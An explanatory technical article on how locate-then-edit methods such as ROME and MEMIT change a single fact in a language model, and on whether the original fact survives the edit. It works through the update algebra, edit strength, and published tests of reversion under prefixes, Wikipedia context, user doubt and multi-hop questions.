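# Whether an edited language model still holds the original fact

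## How a model recalls a fact and how an edit changes it

Knowledge editing techniques change a single fact in a language model without retraining it. A developer might use them to replace outdated information or correct an error. The best-known techniques alter the weights (the numbers learned in training) in one or a few layers and leave the rest of the network unchanged. After a successful edit, the model gives the new answer, but the network may still hold the old one. This matters most when the edit was meant to remove information.

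The example used throughout comes from *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026). A model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "radium" before an edit and with "krypton" after it. The new answer is deliberately false, so the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, and if "krypton" appears, the edit probably put it there. Researchers write such a fact as a triple (s, r, o), where the subject s is Marie Curie, the relation r is *discovered*, and the object o is the original answer, radium. The new answer, krypton, is written o*.

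### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2 XL, which goes by the name of the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to that vector, the output of its attention heads and the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron):

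x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where i is the token's position, l the layer, a the attention output and m the MLP output. Nothing in the sum deletes anything. A layer can counter an earlier contribution only by adding something that points the other way. After the last layer, the output layer turns the vector at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary (a logit), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

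An MLP works on one position at a time and has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a pattern of activity called the *key*. The second multiplies the key to produce a *value*. If we think of the MLP as a memory, the key identifies Curie and the value holds things the model has learned about her.

Only attention heads move information between positions in the network. Each head gives every available position a weight that determines how much it reads from there, then passes the vectors it reads through further matrices and adds the result to its own position. Separate learned parameters control these two steps. Because the matrices transform the vectors, a head can read from "Curie" and write something that favours "radium". A head can read only from its own position and earlier ones, so what the model gathers at the token "Curie"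 can't depend on the later word "discovered" and has to serve for any question about her.

### Three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how an answer usually gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model already completed correctly. They either set a component's output to zero (ablation) or blocked attention heads from reading certain positions, then measured how much the model's predictions worsened.

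First, the early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. Geva and colleagues took the 50 vocabulary items that scored highest for this vector and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the items at layer 40 of GPT-2 included *Marvel*, *Avenger* and *Stark*. Ablating ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, while ablating attention cut it by less than 30%.

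Next, the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. In "Marie Curie discovered", the relation word is already the last token, but in "The element that Marie Curie discovered is", information about the relation has to move from "discovered" to "is". When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the non-subject words, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. This happened in earlier layers than those where the subject mattered.

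Then attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute by reading from "Curie" and writing "radium" at the last token. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The heads did more than copy a finished answer, since the answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the vocabulary in the enriched subject vector and extraction raised it to first. Nearly a third of GPT-2's prompts showed no extraction by attention, so the three steps describe the usual process but may not be the only one.

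A head that extracts "radium" may also store knowledge in its own weights. To check, Geva and colleagues multiplied a head's copying matrices by the model's token embeddings on both sides, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. They then tested whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring outputs for any token of the subject. At least one head met this test in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. About 150 heads in GPT-2 held such pairs, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and one of them linked *iPod* to *Apple*.

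An edit to MLP weights changes the vector that an attention head receives from "Curie", but it doesn't change the weights of any head. If a head has itself learned to map Curie to radium, the edit leaves that mapping unchanged.

The percentages need some care, though, because the table takes raw token embeddings as input, whereas a head in a running model receives vectors that earlier layers have changed. Some of the pairs are also more like guesses from a name than facts. In one published example, a head linked the token *van* in "Philippus van Limborch" to *Amsterdam*, and it would presumably do the same for many Dutch names. Such a head can make the original answer more likely without containing anything about the person.

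The account also fits some model families less well than others. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and LLaMA showed the expected early MLP contribution, but in Qwen, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. One of their interventions pointed to early attention and another barely detected it, which they attributed to the second failing to suppress attention properly. Their main results also come from small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. But several editing studies use Qwen, where the MLP layers may play a smaller part in recall.

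### Why editors chose the MLP layers

The case for editing MLP layers came from *causal tracing*, an experiment that Meng, Bau and colleagues described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts under three conditions. A clean run recorded every internal vector. A corrupted run added random noise to the subject's tokens to obscure the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. A third run kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its clean value. If the probability rose again, that vector must have carried information the model needed for the answer. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention was more important at the last token of the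 prompt.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall the properties of a subject, and they built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test the idea. ROME changes the second matrix of a single MLP so that Curie's key retrieves a value that makes the model output "krypton". Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads the change over several MLP layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. These layers are only loosely in the middle, since in GPT-J they are layers 3 to 8 of 28. Methods that first find the layers that seem to hold a fact and then compute a change to their weights are called locate-then-edit methods. They are still in use, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) takes MEMIT as its representative of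 the type.

Causal tracing finds vectors that are enough to restore a model's answer after noise disrupts it, but this doesn't show that the fact is stored only there. In 2023, Hase and colleagues showed that editing weights outside the location found by tracing can also change a fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights held the original fact.

### What the usual scores measure

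ROME came with CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 records that later studies have used widely. Each record contains a false answer to which the unedited model gives a lower probability than the true one, rewordings of the prompt, and prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is correct. Each of the three main scores is the share of prompts that pass a comparison of two probabilities. The prompts below are illustrations based on the running example.

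| Score | A prompt of this kind | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Marie Curie discovered | P(krypton) > P(radium) |
| Paraphrase | The element found by Marie Curie was | P(krypton) > P(radium) |
| Specificity (neighbourhood) | Pierre Curie discovered | P(radium) > P(krypton) |

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for paraphrase and 75.4% for specificity, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. These are strong results for making the model give the new answer without disturbing neighbouring facts.

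Passing these tests has very little to do with whether the model still holds the original answer, radium. Efficacy and paraphrase scores compare two answers at the output, and an edit passes if krypton is more likely than radium by any margin. Specificity scores do check for the original answer, but on prompts about a different person. The other common benchmark, zsRE, checks whether the new answer is the model's top choice, so it cannot show whether the original remains either. Holmov and colleagues also object that the claim that an edit overwrites knowledge rests only on a change in behaviour.

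The lead is usually very large. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues reported an average gap of 97.9 percentage points between the two probabilities, which leaves radium with almost none. But softmax can turn a modest difference in logits into a large gap in probability. The ratio between two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so a lead of 5 makes one answer about 148 times as likely as the other, say 90% against 0.6%. A component deep in the network could therefore add a good deal to radium's logit and still barely change the final probabilities. The gap also describes only one prompt. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that models with near-perfect efficacy could return to the original answer when extra text came before the prompt.

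### Reading the vectors inside the model

If the output cannot settle the matter, the next place to look is the residual stream. The usual instrument is the *logit lens*. It takes the vector h at some intermediate layer and sends it straight to the output layer, as though the layers in between had nothing to add:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] · W

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns vectors into logits. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary at that layer. With it, one can follow radium and krypton upwards through an edited model and see where each gains or loses ground, as Xie and colleagues did with original and new answers in theirs. The word lists for "Iron Man" came from the same kind of projection.

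The logit lens gives only rough readings. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails to produce plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and the OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Even where its predictions are sensible, they are biased towards some vocabulary items. These problems arise partly because layers encode information differently, so applying the output layer to a vector from a much earlier layer can give misleading results. Their *tuned lens* applies a small learned correction at each layer, which makes the predictions less biased and closer to the model's final output. A lens trained on a base model also worked well on a fine-tuned version of it, but they did not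 test the method on a model with edited facts.

A lens can miss radium if the model encodes it in a form that the output layer cannot read at that depth. It can also show radium when the model makes no use of it, and to check this one would have to ablate the component that wrote it and see whether the answer changes. Facts pose a further difficulty, because radium is connected to Marie Curie in many ways besides her discovery of it, from her research to the name of her institute. A high rank for "radium" at the token "Curie" could come from any of these connections, and an edit meant to remove only the discovery should leave the others intact.

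Suppose an edited model is asked what Marie Curie discovered. It answers "krypton" to the original prompt and to every rewording in the test set, but a lens shows "radium" ranked high somewhere in its middle layers. Has the edit removed radium as an answer, or does krypton usually outrank it?

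## What the edit formula replaces and what it leaves

We can use the algebra of the edit to partly answer whether the edited model still holds the original fact. ROME's formula sets what one matrix outputs for one key, and it also lets us calculate the matrix's output for every other key.

### The ROME update

Let W be the MLP matrix that ROME edits, so that a key k produces the value Wk. To derive the change, Meng and colleagues treated W as a memory that training had already filled. Suppose the keys it has learned are the columns of a matrix K, and the values that go with them are the columns of a matrix V. They assumed that W fits the two together as well as any matrix can, so that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². A matrix with that property satisfies

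W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

where ᵀ stands for the transpose, which turns columns into rows.

The edited matrix, W′, has to keep the same error as low as possible while meeting one exact condition, W′k* = v*. Here k* is Marie Curie's key and v* is a value that makes the model answer "krypton". Minimising under a condition brings in an extra unknown, a vector Λ known as a Lagrange multiplier, and the equation becomes

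W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtracting the earlier equation from this one removes V. If we write C for K Kᵀ, we have (W′ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The condition W′k* = v* then determines Λ. Applying both sides to k* gives v* = Wk* + Λ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), so Λ is v* − Wk* divided by the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. The full update is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

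The factor v* − Wk* is a column, the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer gives now. The factor (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row that responds to keys resembling Curie's. Multiplying a column by a row makes a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same one, which is what "rank one" means in ROME's name. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the condition holds exactly.

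Nobody can list the keys and values that a trained model has learned, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula also doesn't require W to be a perfect fit, because minimizing the squared change to the layer's outputs on existing keys gives the same formula.

The algebra takes k* and v* as given, but how ROME chooses them affects what remains of the original fact. To compute k*, ROME places 50 short random texts, each 2 to 10 tokens long, before the subject's name and averages the resulting keys at the name's last token. For v*, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes "krypton" as likely as possible when it replaces the MLP's output at "Curie". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Marie Curie is a". This objective does not include radium. The probability of radium falls because probabilities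 sum to one, and the search can bring that about by adding support for krypton, countering support for radium, or changing what later layers read. The formula guarantees that the layer outputs v* at k*, but v* may still carry information that favours radium.

### Edit strength

Applying W′ to any key k, and not just k*, gives

W′k = Wk + a(k) (v* − Wk*), where a(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The edit strength a(k) is the fraction of the change that the layer applies when it receives k. At k* it equals 1, the two Wk* terms cancel, and the output is exactly v*. When a(k) is 0, the layer behaves as it did before the edit. In between, the layer adds only part of the change to its old output, so more of the old output survives when a(k) is smaller. The inverse of C limits how widely the edit spreads by discounting directions that many keys share. A key therefore gets a high a(k) only if it shares something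 fairly distinctive with Curie's key.

Words that come after the subject can't change its key, so the edit applies at the same strength to "Marie Curie discovered", "Marie Curie was born in" and any other prompt that begins with her name. This includes prompts the edit was not meant to change. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) shows a consequence in GPT-J. When two edits concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, and the earlier edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

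Words before the subject change the key. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) measured a closely related quantity, the similarity between keys after whitening (a rescaling by their covariance), and found that long added context reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a learned prefix reduced what a MEMIT edit wrote by 64% to 87%, depending on the model. Describing the subject differently should also change the key. For example, "The first woman to win a Nobel Prize discovered" doesn't contain the token "Curie", so the edit may barely activate.

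Different people can also have similar keys. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, for example, Michael Jordan's keys are very close to those of a prefix related to Kobe Bryant. An edit about one player could then change answers about the other.

### MEMIT's version

MEMIT has to store many facts at once, so it can't use ROME's formula for a single condition. Meng and colleagues instead minimised the squared error over the old associations and the new ones together. For each edited layer this gives the change

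Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ has one column for each edited fact, holding the subject's key. The matching column of R holds the difference between the value the layer should output and the value it outputs now. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of inputs, multiplied by a constant λ, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the old associations get.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) distinguishes ROME, which imposes the new value as an equality, from MEMIT, which relaxes it to a least-squares goal. For a single fact, let q = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. MEMIT's change at key k is then the gap multiplied by a(k) and by q/(1 + q). Because q/(1 + q) is always below 1, the layer moves only part of the way to the new value, even at k*. If q were 9, it would move 90% of the way there. A larger λ would make q smaller and so reduce the change. With several facts in the batch, the change at any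 key is a weighted mixture of all their gaps.

MEMIT spreads an edit across several layers. It first finds a vector δ that produces the new answer when added to the residual stream at the last edited layer, then works upwards, assigning each layer a share of δ. In GPT-J, where it edits six layers, it assigns a sixth of δ to the lowest, a fifth of what is still missing to the next, and so on up to the last, which gets everything that remains. MEMIT recomputes what is missing before each step, so higher layers can make up for shortfalls in lower ones, but a shortfall in the last layer remains. Each layer has its own key, so a changed prompt can weaken the edit by different amounts in different layers.

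ROME edits a layer to output a new value, whereas MEMIT's target is explicitly the old vector plus δ. Anything in the old vector that pointed to radium is still part of the sum unless δ happens to counter it.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show how edit strength affects the answer. Suppose each component adds a fixed amount to the logits of radium and krypton at the end of the prompt, and the final logit is the sum. Before the edit, the edited layer gives radium 4 and krypton 0. The new value v* gives radium 0 and krypton 10. All other components together give radium 3 and krypton 0. We also hold Wk fixed, so a different prompt changes a(k) but not the layer's original output.

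The edited layer then gives radium 4(1 − a), and the total for radium is 4(1 − a) + 3. The total for krypton is 10a.

| Edit strength a | Radium | Krypton | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | krypton |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 8 | krypton |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 2 | radium |
| 0 | 7 | 0 | radium |

At full strength, krypton leads by 7, which makes it about 1,100 times as likely as radium. At 0.8, the lead is 4.2, and krypton is still about 67 times as likely. Both edits would count as clear successes in an evaluation of the output, even though radium keeps 3 of its original 7 points at full strength and 3.8 at 0.8.

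Suppose that the edited layer was the only source of the answer, so the other components add no support for radium. At a = 0.2, radium still leads by 3.2 to 2. So if a new prompt brings radium back, the reason may be that the edited matrix received a key that the edit barely covers, and the result doesn't show that the fact was stored outside the edited layer. Showing that other components hold the fact would require finding support for radium while a is still close to 1.

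The example leaves out several things that happen in a real model. A new prompt changes Wk as well as a(k), so the layer may support radium less than before. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector according to its size, so a large edit shrinks the effect of every other contribution. Most importantly, the 3 points from other components wouldn't stay fixed, because later layers take the edited vector as input and may support radium less as a result.

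### Where the original answer could remain

After a ROME edit, there are at least four places where radium could survive:

- The edited matrix itself, under other keys. The update changes the response along one direction of key space and leaves the rest as it was. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, write the edited matrix as the old weights plus an update, and suggest that part of it may still encode the original object.
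- Other MLP layers. ROME leaves all of them unchanged, and MEMIT most of them.
- The weights of attention heads, some of which link subjects directly to attributes, as Geva and colleagues found. Meng and colleagues also saw more early attention in their traces of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, and suggested that attention parameters may play a larger part in storing facts there.
- The token embeddings. The residual stream at "Curie" begins with the embedding of that token. An embedding is unlikely to hold the whole fact, but a head could use it as the starting point for one.

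These are only possibilities, and unchanged weights don't prove that the model can still use them to answer. A later MLP could have learned to add radium in response to something the edited layer used to write. If the edit removes that cue, the MLP's weights are intact but the model no longer outputs the fact.

### Evidence for several routes to one fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where a fact seems to be stored. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much information about the answer the MLP outputs carried at different depths, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. They made the same ROME edit at each of nine layers in turn and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share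 of the largest possible increase.

Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better at layers with a strong tracing effect. An edit that replaces a stored fact should work better at those layers. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

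ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Scores varied so little within a layer that no measure could have predicted much of the variation, which makes these correlations less striking than they look. But Hase and colleagues also repeated the comparison with other scores, GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning, and different editing goals, such as lowering the probability of the correct answer instead of inserting a new one. Across all the editing goals and methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

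ROME edits succeeded almost every time. They are usually made in layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), and edits there changed the answers even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others, and that many layers could store a fact, though only some do. If so, a successful edit may leave the weights that originally supplied radium untouched, though causal tracing gives only indirect evidence of where those weights are. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

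In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the question by removing parts of the recall process in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. For each layer, they calculated how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on a different prompt and measured how much the logit fell.

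For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the removed layer's direct contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, after the output of attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 added more support for the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less when it had less support. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

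Backup attention layers suggest that a model can reach the same answer by more than one route, but not all of this self-repair comes from a second route. A layer's direct contribution was most closely related to the later compensation at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from late MLPs suppressing the answer less, and weaker suppression of radium doesn't require another copy of the fact.

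A ROME edit also differs from an ablation because it replaces support for radium with strong support for krypton. Holmov and colleagues ask how a change to one layer can succeed if knowledge has redundant routes. One possible explanation is that the backup layers respond to a missing answer, and after an edit no answer is missing. McGrath and colleagues leave open what the backup layers respond to, so this is still a guess.

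### Erasure, competition and suppression

There are three accounts of what a successful edit does to the original answer. Under *erasure*, the model no longer encodes radium as the thing Marie Curie discovered, in the edited matrix or anywhere else. Under *competition*, some components still add support for radium at the end of the prompt, but krypton gets more, as in the row of the worked example where krypton scores higher than radium, 10 to 3. Under *suppression*, the model still encodes the fact, but the edit stops the model from retrieving it, so little support for radium reaches the last token.

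Holmov and colleagues argue that the edit suppresses the original fact, which stays encoded but doesn't appear in the output. In their account, the edited weights write an unusually strong signal at the subject, and later attention heads draw too heavily on it. When they separated the contributions of attention and MLP layers, attention after the edited layer differed sharply between edited and original facts, while the later MLPs followed broadly similar paths. This fits suppression, but the similar MLP paths are weaker evidence than direct support for radium in the edited model would be.

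The accounts predict different results on the edited prompt itself, where a is close to 1. Each test in the table keeps the edited weights, because restoring the old ones would bring back radium whichever account is correct.

| Test on the edited model | Erasure | Competition | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure support for radium at the last token | Almost none | Substantial | Almost none |
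| Subtract krypton's support at the last token | Radium stays low | Radium leads | Radium stays low |
| Give later heads their pre-edit attention weights | No new support for radium | Little change | Support for radium returns |

The last test shows whether the edit erased the original fact or only suppressed it. Attention weights only set which positions a head reads from, so support for radium can return only if the edited model still had information that favoured it. The test should measure support for radium rather than the final answer, because the model may still answer krypton even if that support returns.

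Changing the prompt is easier to try but does less to distinguish the explanations. If lowering a(k) brings radium back, erasure is false in the strict sense, but competition and suppression both allow this. A failure to bring it back is weak evidence for erasure, since another prompt might succeed. The model could also guess radium from Curie's other links to it, which would produce a false positive.

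More than one account can be true of the same edit. ROME could remove the edited layer's support for radium at k*, leave a few attention heads still writing it, and shift other heads' attention away from the positions where they used to read it. The mixture could differ between facts and between prompts about the same fact.

Self-repair makes it risky to use ablation to tell the accounts apart. If radium fails to appear after one removes the heads that carry krypton, the result looks like erasure or suppression. But later layers may have restored krypton, as they restored correct answers in the experiments by McGrath and colleagues. One would therefore have to remeasure what the remaining layers contribute to both answers after each ablation.

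## Testing the edited model with different prompts

An auditor can start by asking the edited model for the fact in other ways. This takes no access to the weights, only the ability to prompt the edited model and, ideally, a copy from before the edit. If the edited model answers "radium" to any of these prompts, the edit doesn't produce "krypton" in every context. What else this shows depends mainly on whether the prompt contained "radium", because models readily copy words from their input and the model may have taken the answer from the prompt.

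### Prompts that contain the original answer

Xie and colleagues call an edit *superficial* if extra text before the prompt brings back the original answer. They tried three kinds of prefix. In the running example, these would be:

- a Wikipedia summary of radium, up to three sentences long
- the word "radium", repeated several times
- a question containing the whole original fact, such as "Did Marie Curie discover radium?"

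They scored the results in two ways. OM is the share of prompts for which the model predicts the original answer. OP is the share for which the original answer is more probable than the new one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. The table gives OM for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on CF-a, a test set that Xie and colleagues built from CounterFact. AlphaEdit is a newer locate-then-edit method that restricts the weight change so that it disturbs other knowledge less.

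| Method | Efficacy | OM, Wikipedia summary | OM, repetition | OM, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These rates come from CF-a, a set of 1,011 cases that had each already reverted under at least one of three editing methods. To build it, Xie and colleagues took facts that the unedited model completed correctly, edited them with ROME, added the prefixes, and kept only the cases in which the original answer came back. They repeated this with MEMIT and with MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight change, and pooled the results. Working out how often an ordinary edit reverts would also require counting the cases they discarded.

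This selection inflates the scores for ROME and MEMIT most directly, because the cases were chosen partly on the basis of those methods' failures. AlphaEdit's results were not used in the selection. Its score of 72.5% shows that Wikipedia prefixes that make the older methods fail usually make AlphaEdit fail too, but the score is still for hard cases.

OP can be high even when the model usually doesn't output the original answer. With Wikipedia prefixes on ZsRE-a, the matching set built from zsRE, MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had an OP of 95.5% but an OM of only 31.8%. In most of these cases, the original answer became more probable than the new one, but the model output something else. The prefix may have weakened the new answer more than it strengthened the original. That would fit the edit formula, since text before the subject can lower the edit strength.

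When the original answer does appear, the obvious alternative explanation is copying. After the prefix "radium radium radium", a model could output "radium" regardless of what it has stored about Marie Curie. A Wikipedia summary of radium might even mention who discovered it, so the model could take the answer from the summary. Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in later layers, but a head could be retrieving "radium" from either the prefix or the subject.

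Putting a different element in the prefix can help test whether the edited model reverts to "radium" only by copying it from the prefix. If the model answers "thallium" after a prefix about thallium as often as it answers "radium" after one about radium, copying is enough to explain the reversion. If only radium has this effect, the model still has some bias towards it, though perhaps only because of Curie's other links to radium.

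### Context about the subject

Prompts that leave out the original answer give stronger evidence because the model can't copy it from the prompt. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested such prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat with 2,000 CounterFact records. Before each prompt, they placed about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia page, with the original answer deleted. They let the model write freely and counted a reversion if the original answer appeared in its output, ignoring anything after words such as "instead of" or "not".

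With this context, ROME's success rate fell from 99.9% to 55.7%, and the original answer appeared in 26.3% of outputs. MEMIT did better, with a success rate of 81.2% and the original answer in 14.5% of outputs. When the question also used a pronoun in place of the subject's name, the original answer appeared more often, in 34.9% of outputs for ROME and 27.3% for MEMIT. A likely reason is that the edit applies only weakly at the pronoun's key.

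A reversion rate of 26.3% is more substantial than it may sound, because the model didn't always give the original answer even before any edit. It did so for only 31.8% of the bare prompts, or 57.0% when the prompt included instructions and examples. The right comparison is the unedited model with the same Wikipedia context. The results for KN, a method that changes individual neurons, offer a rough substitute. KN produced the new answer for only 2.3% of the bare prompts, so it left the model close to unedited in this respect. With the Wikipedia context, the KN model gave the original answer 50.8% of the time. Compared with that rate, ROME's edits prevented only about half of the original answers, and MEMIT's prevented about 70%.

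Deleting one word doesn't remove every hint. Marie Curie's page without "radium" would still mention radioactivity, and a model could guess the word from that. The auditor can check by replacing her name throughout with an invented one. If the model still answers "radium", the context is enough to suggest it.

Conversation raises the same problem. Ma and colleagues made 50 successful MEMIT edits to the same model and had GPT-4, playing an ordinary user, talk to it for up to five turns about related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model returned to the original answer, and in another 22% it rejected the new answer without settling on either. Ma and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to suggest either answer, but the example in their instructions, where the edit changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a baseball player, includes a suggested question about "the king of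 basketball". An auditor would need to check the conversations for hints like this.

The edited model was also generally unreliable. Human annotators found obvious false statements in 78% of the conversations, including a claim that the United Kingdom borders China. Some reversions to the original fact may occur because the model contradicts itself under questioning, which unedited models can also do.

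### Prompts that express doubt

Users often challenge an answer, and edited models tend to change their answers in response. Ma and colleagues wrote two challenges to test this. In the first, the user objects that the answer must be something else and asks the model to think again. In the second, the user claims to be sure of the original answer, radium, agrees that it is right, and repeats the question. An auditor should score the two separately because only the second includes the original answer.

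*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested 120 CounterFact edits this way. Its scores, given here as percentages, measure how well the model keeps the new answer when challenged.

| Model and method | Challenge without the original answer | Challenge with the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 25% | 3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, ROME | 3% | 41% |
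| LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT | 12% | 54% |

Copying from the prompt could explain why naming the original answer weakened the edit more in GPT-2 XL. But LLaMA2-7B kept the new answer less often when the challenge left the original out, so an edit can fail even when the prompt doesn't contain the original answer.

But these scores don't measure how often radium returned. The first challenge states that krypton is wrong, so a model that defers to the user should give another answer, which could be polonium as easily as radium. Ma and colleagues did measure how often the original answer returned, and reported rates of 40.7% for ROME and 33.9% for MEMIT on Llama-2-7B-chat. However, they gave a single figure for doubt, so their results don't show how much of it came from the challenge that names the answer.

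Challenging the unedited model when it answers "radium" provides a baseline. If it changes its answer as often as the edited model does, the model tends to change its answers when challenged, and this has little to do with the edit. Ma and colleagues showed one example in which the unedited model kept the correct answer, but one example is not enough to estimate a rate. If the edited model replaces "krypton" with "radium" far more often than with other plausible elements, that is better evidence that a preference for radium survived the edit than the loss of "krypton" alone.

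### Multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question requires the model to combine facts. The edited fact can come first, as in "The atomic number of the element that Marie Curie discovered is", where the answer should change from 88 to 36. It can also come last, as in "The first woman to win a Nobel Prize discovered", where the model must identify the woman as Marie Curie before naming the element. The benchmarks MQuAKE and RippleEdits contain many such questions.

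Edits tend to fail when a question requires several facts in sequence and the edited fact comes last. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, using 3,000 MQuAKE questions and GPT-J edited with PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT. Unusually, they also recorded how often the unedited model gave the old answers.

| Position of the edited fact | Old answer, unedited model | Old answer, edited model | New answer, unedited model | New answer, edited model |
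|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38.4% | 23.6% | 6.0% | 12.1% |
| Last | 44.3% | 41.9% | 7.0% | 6.5% |

When the edited fact came last, the edited model gave the old answer about 95% as often as before the edit, and it gave the new answer no more often than before. When the edited fact came first, old answers fell by about 15 percentage points but new ones rose by only 6, so many of the lost old answers must have been replaced by answers that were neither old nor new.

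Zhang and colleagues propose that the model looks up the same fact in different places depending on the prompt. To answer a direct question, it relies on the shallow MLP layers that locate-then-edit methods change. A two-hop question doesn't name the subject, so the model has to infer it first. Using the logit lens on GPT-J, they found that information at the last token about the inferred subject peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. Both peaks come after the shallow layers that the edit changed, so deeper MLP layers could still supply the old fact.

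One experiment tested the order of events by reducing the information about the inferred subject at the last token. In layers 17 to 19, this lowered the final probability of the answer, while reducing the information about an unrelated word had no clear effect. The evidence that deeper MLPs retrieve the fact is less direct, because the experiment on those MLPs measured the change in each MLP's own output rather than in the model's final answer.

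A second round of editing supports their account better. When they also edited deeper layers, using two-hop prompts, the share of old answers fell from 41.9% to 24.3% on questions where the edited fact comes last. In a separate comparison, using the two-hop prompts to edit shallow layers instead did not improve multi-hop accuracy over PMET alone. So these questions seem to depend on layers that the original edit did not change, at least in GPT-J.

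A wrong answer to a multi-hop question isn't always a sign that the model retrieved the original fact. There are several ways to fail:

- The model never connected krypton to its other facts. It might know that Curie "discovered krypton" and still be unable to go from there to 36.
- It learned the whole question as a single association. A model that has often seen Curie's element described by its atomic number could answer 88 without going through radium.
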